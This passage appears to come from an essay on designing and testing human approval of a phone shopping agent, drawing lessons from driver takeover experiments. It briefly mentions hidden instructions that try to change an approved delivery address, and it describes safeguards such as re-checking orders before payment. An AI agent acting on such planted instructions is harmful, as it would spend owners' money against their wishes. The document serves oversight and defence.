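| Time allowed | Until the delivery slot expires, with the expiry time on the screen and one reminder |
| Message | Replacements and guesses first, then items with sizes, total, address and card |
| Proof of control | Face, fingerprint or passcode on a screen that the phone itself draws, separate from the agent and the shop |
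| Default | Buy nothing, save the cart and report that the order is unfinished |
| Test measures | Planted errors caught, purchases without approval, needless prompts and time spent checking |

The proof of control needs to cover one exact order. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive, and that the screen may change between an agent's check and its action. If the delivery fee rises from $3 to $9 after the owner approves the order, the phone shouldn't use that approval to pay the new total. It should compare the items, total, address and payee with the approved version immediately before payment, and ask again if anything differs.

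This also gives some protection against hidden instructions that try to change the address after the owner has approved it, but not against the owner approving the wrong address. Putting replacements and guesses at the top of the message should help, because the owner hasn't yet made those choices. The message should leave out green ticks, because they made users more confident without making them more accurate.

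For a regular order from the same shop to the same address, the owner could approve a spending limit in advance and then get a chance to cancel each order instead of a prompt to approve it. This saves time and keeps prompts rare enough that the owner reads them. But a wrong order below the limit goes through if the owner doesn't look.

During a longer task the agent may need to pause earlier, and the checkpoint model can suggest when.

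### How to test a handover

Most takeover experiments are too small to measure the slowest responses. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one driver in 1,000 is late, a carmaker needs about 3,000 takeovers without a single late one. The simulator experiments in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) gave each participant nine takeovers, so twenty people would produce 180. Even if none were late, 180 takeovers would show only that fewer than about 1.7% are late. Nine takeovers by one person are also weaker evidence than one takeover by each of nine people.

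Both experiments issued the request 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. This is efficient for collecting data, but participants who expect an interruption within a minute are unlikely to become absorbed in anything. A better test would include longer and less predictable waits, older drivers, tired drivers and people with a phone in one hand. It would also vary the hazard, as *When Context Dominates* (2026) does by combining a pedestrian or a crash ahead with different secondary tasks.

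Researchers need more than one measure of how well a driver controls the car after a takeover. They often record the shortest time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if it kept its speed and path. A driver can improve this figure by braking violently, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if someone is close behind. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures of the car's movement with drivers' own experience. Recording should continue for at least 40 seconds after the takeover, long enough for the steering to settle.

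A test of whether people miss failures has to keep the failures rare. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, drivers met eight silent failures in about 14 minutes. This suited a study of how people correct the steering, but such frequent failures gave the drivers every reason to stay alert. A failure can properly surprise each participant only once, so each provides one result. Even with 76 participants, Victor and colleagues' finding that 28% hit an obstacle has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. An equivalent test for phones would plant a wrong size or address in an otherwise normal order, weeks after the owner began using the agent.

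A handover request is needless if the system could safely have continued, which engineers can check by replaying the recorded trip in a simulation. They should also measure how people respond to the next real request after a needless one. Pakdamanian and colleagues added four false requests to each session so that drivers couldn't assume every request was real. However, an owner who gets four false requests in a month may react quite differently from a volunteer who gets four in an hour.

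To measure how behaviour changes over months of use, a carmaker could invite owners back after six months, compare their first takeover on that visit with the one they made when the car was new, and ask them what the system can't do. Fleet records would show whether they now respond later, check fewer mirrors or ignore the early notice. Phone makers could, with owners' consent, record how quickly owners approve orders and how often they open the cart. If approval time falls from 20 seconds to two and owners approve orders containing planted errors, they have stopped supervising.
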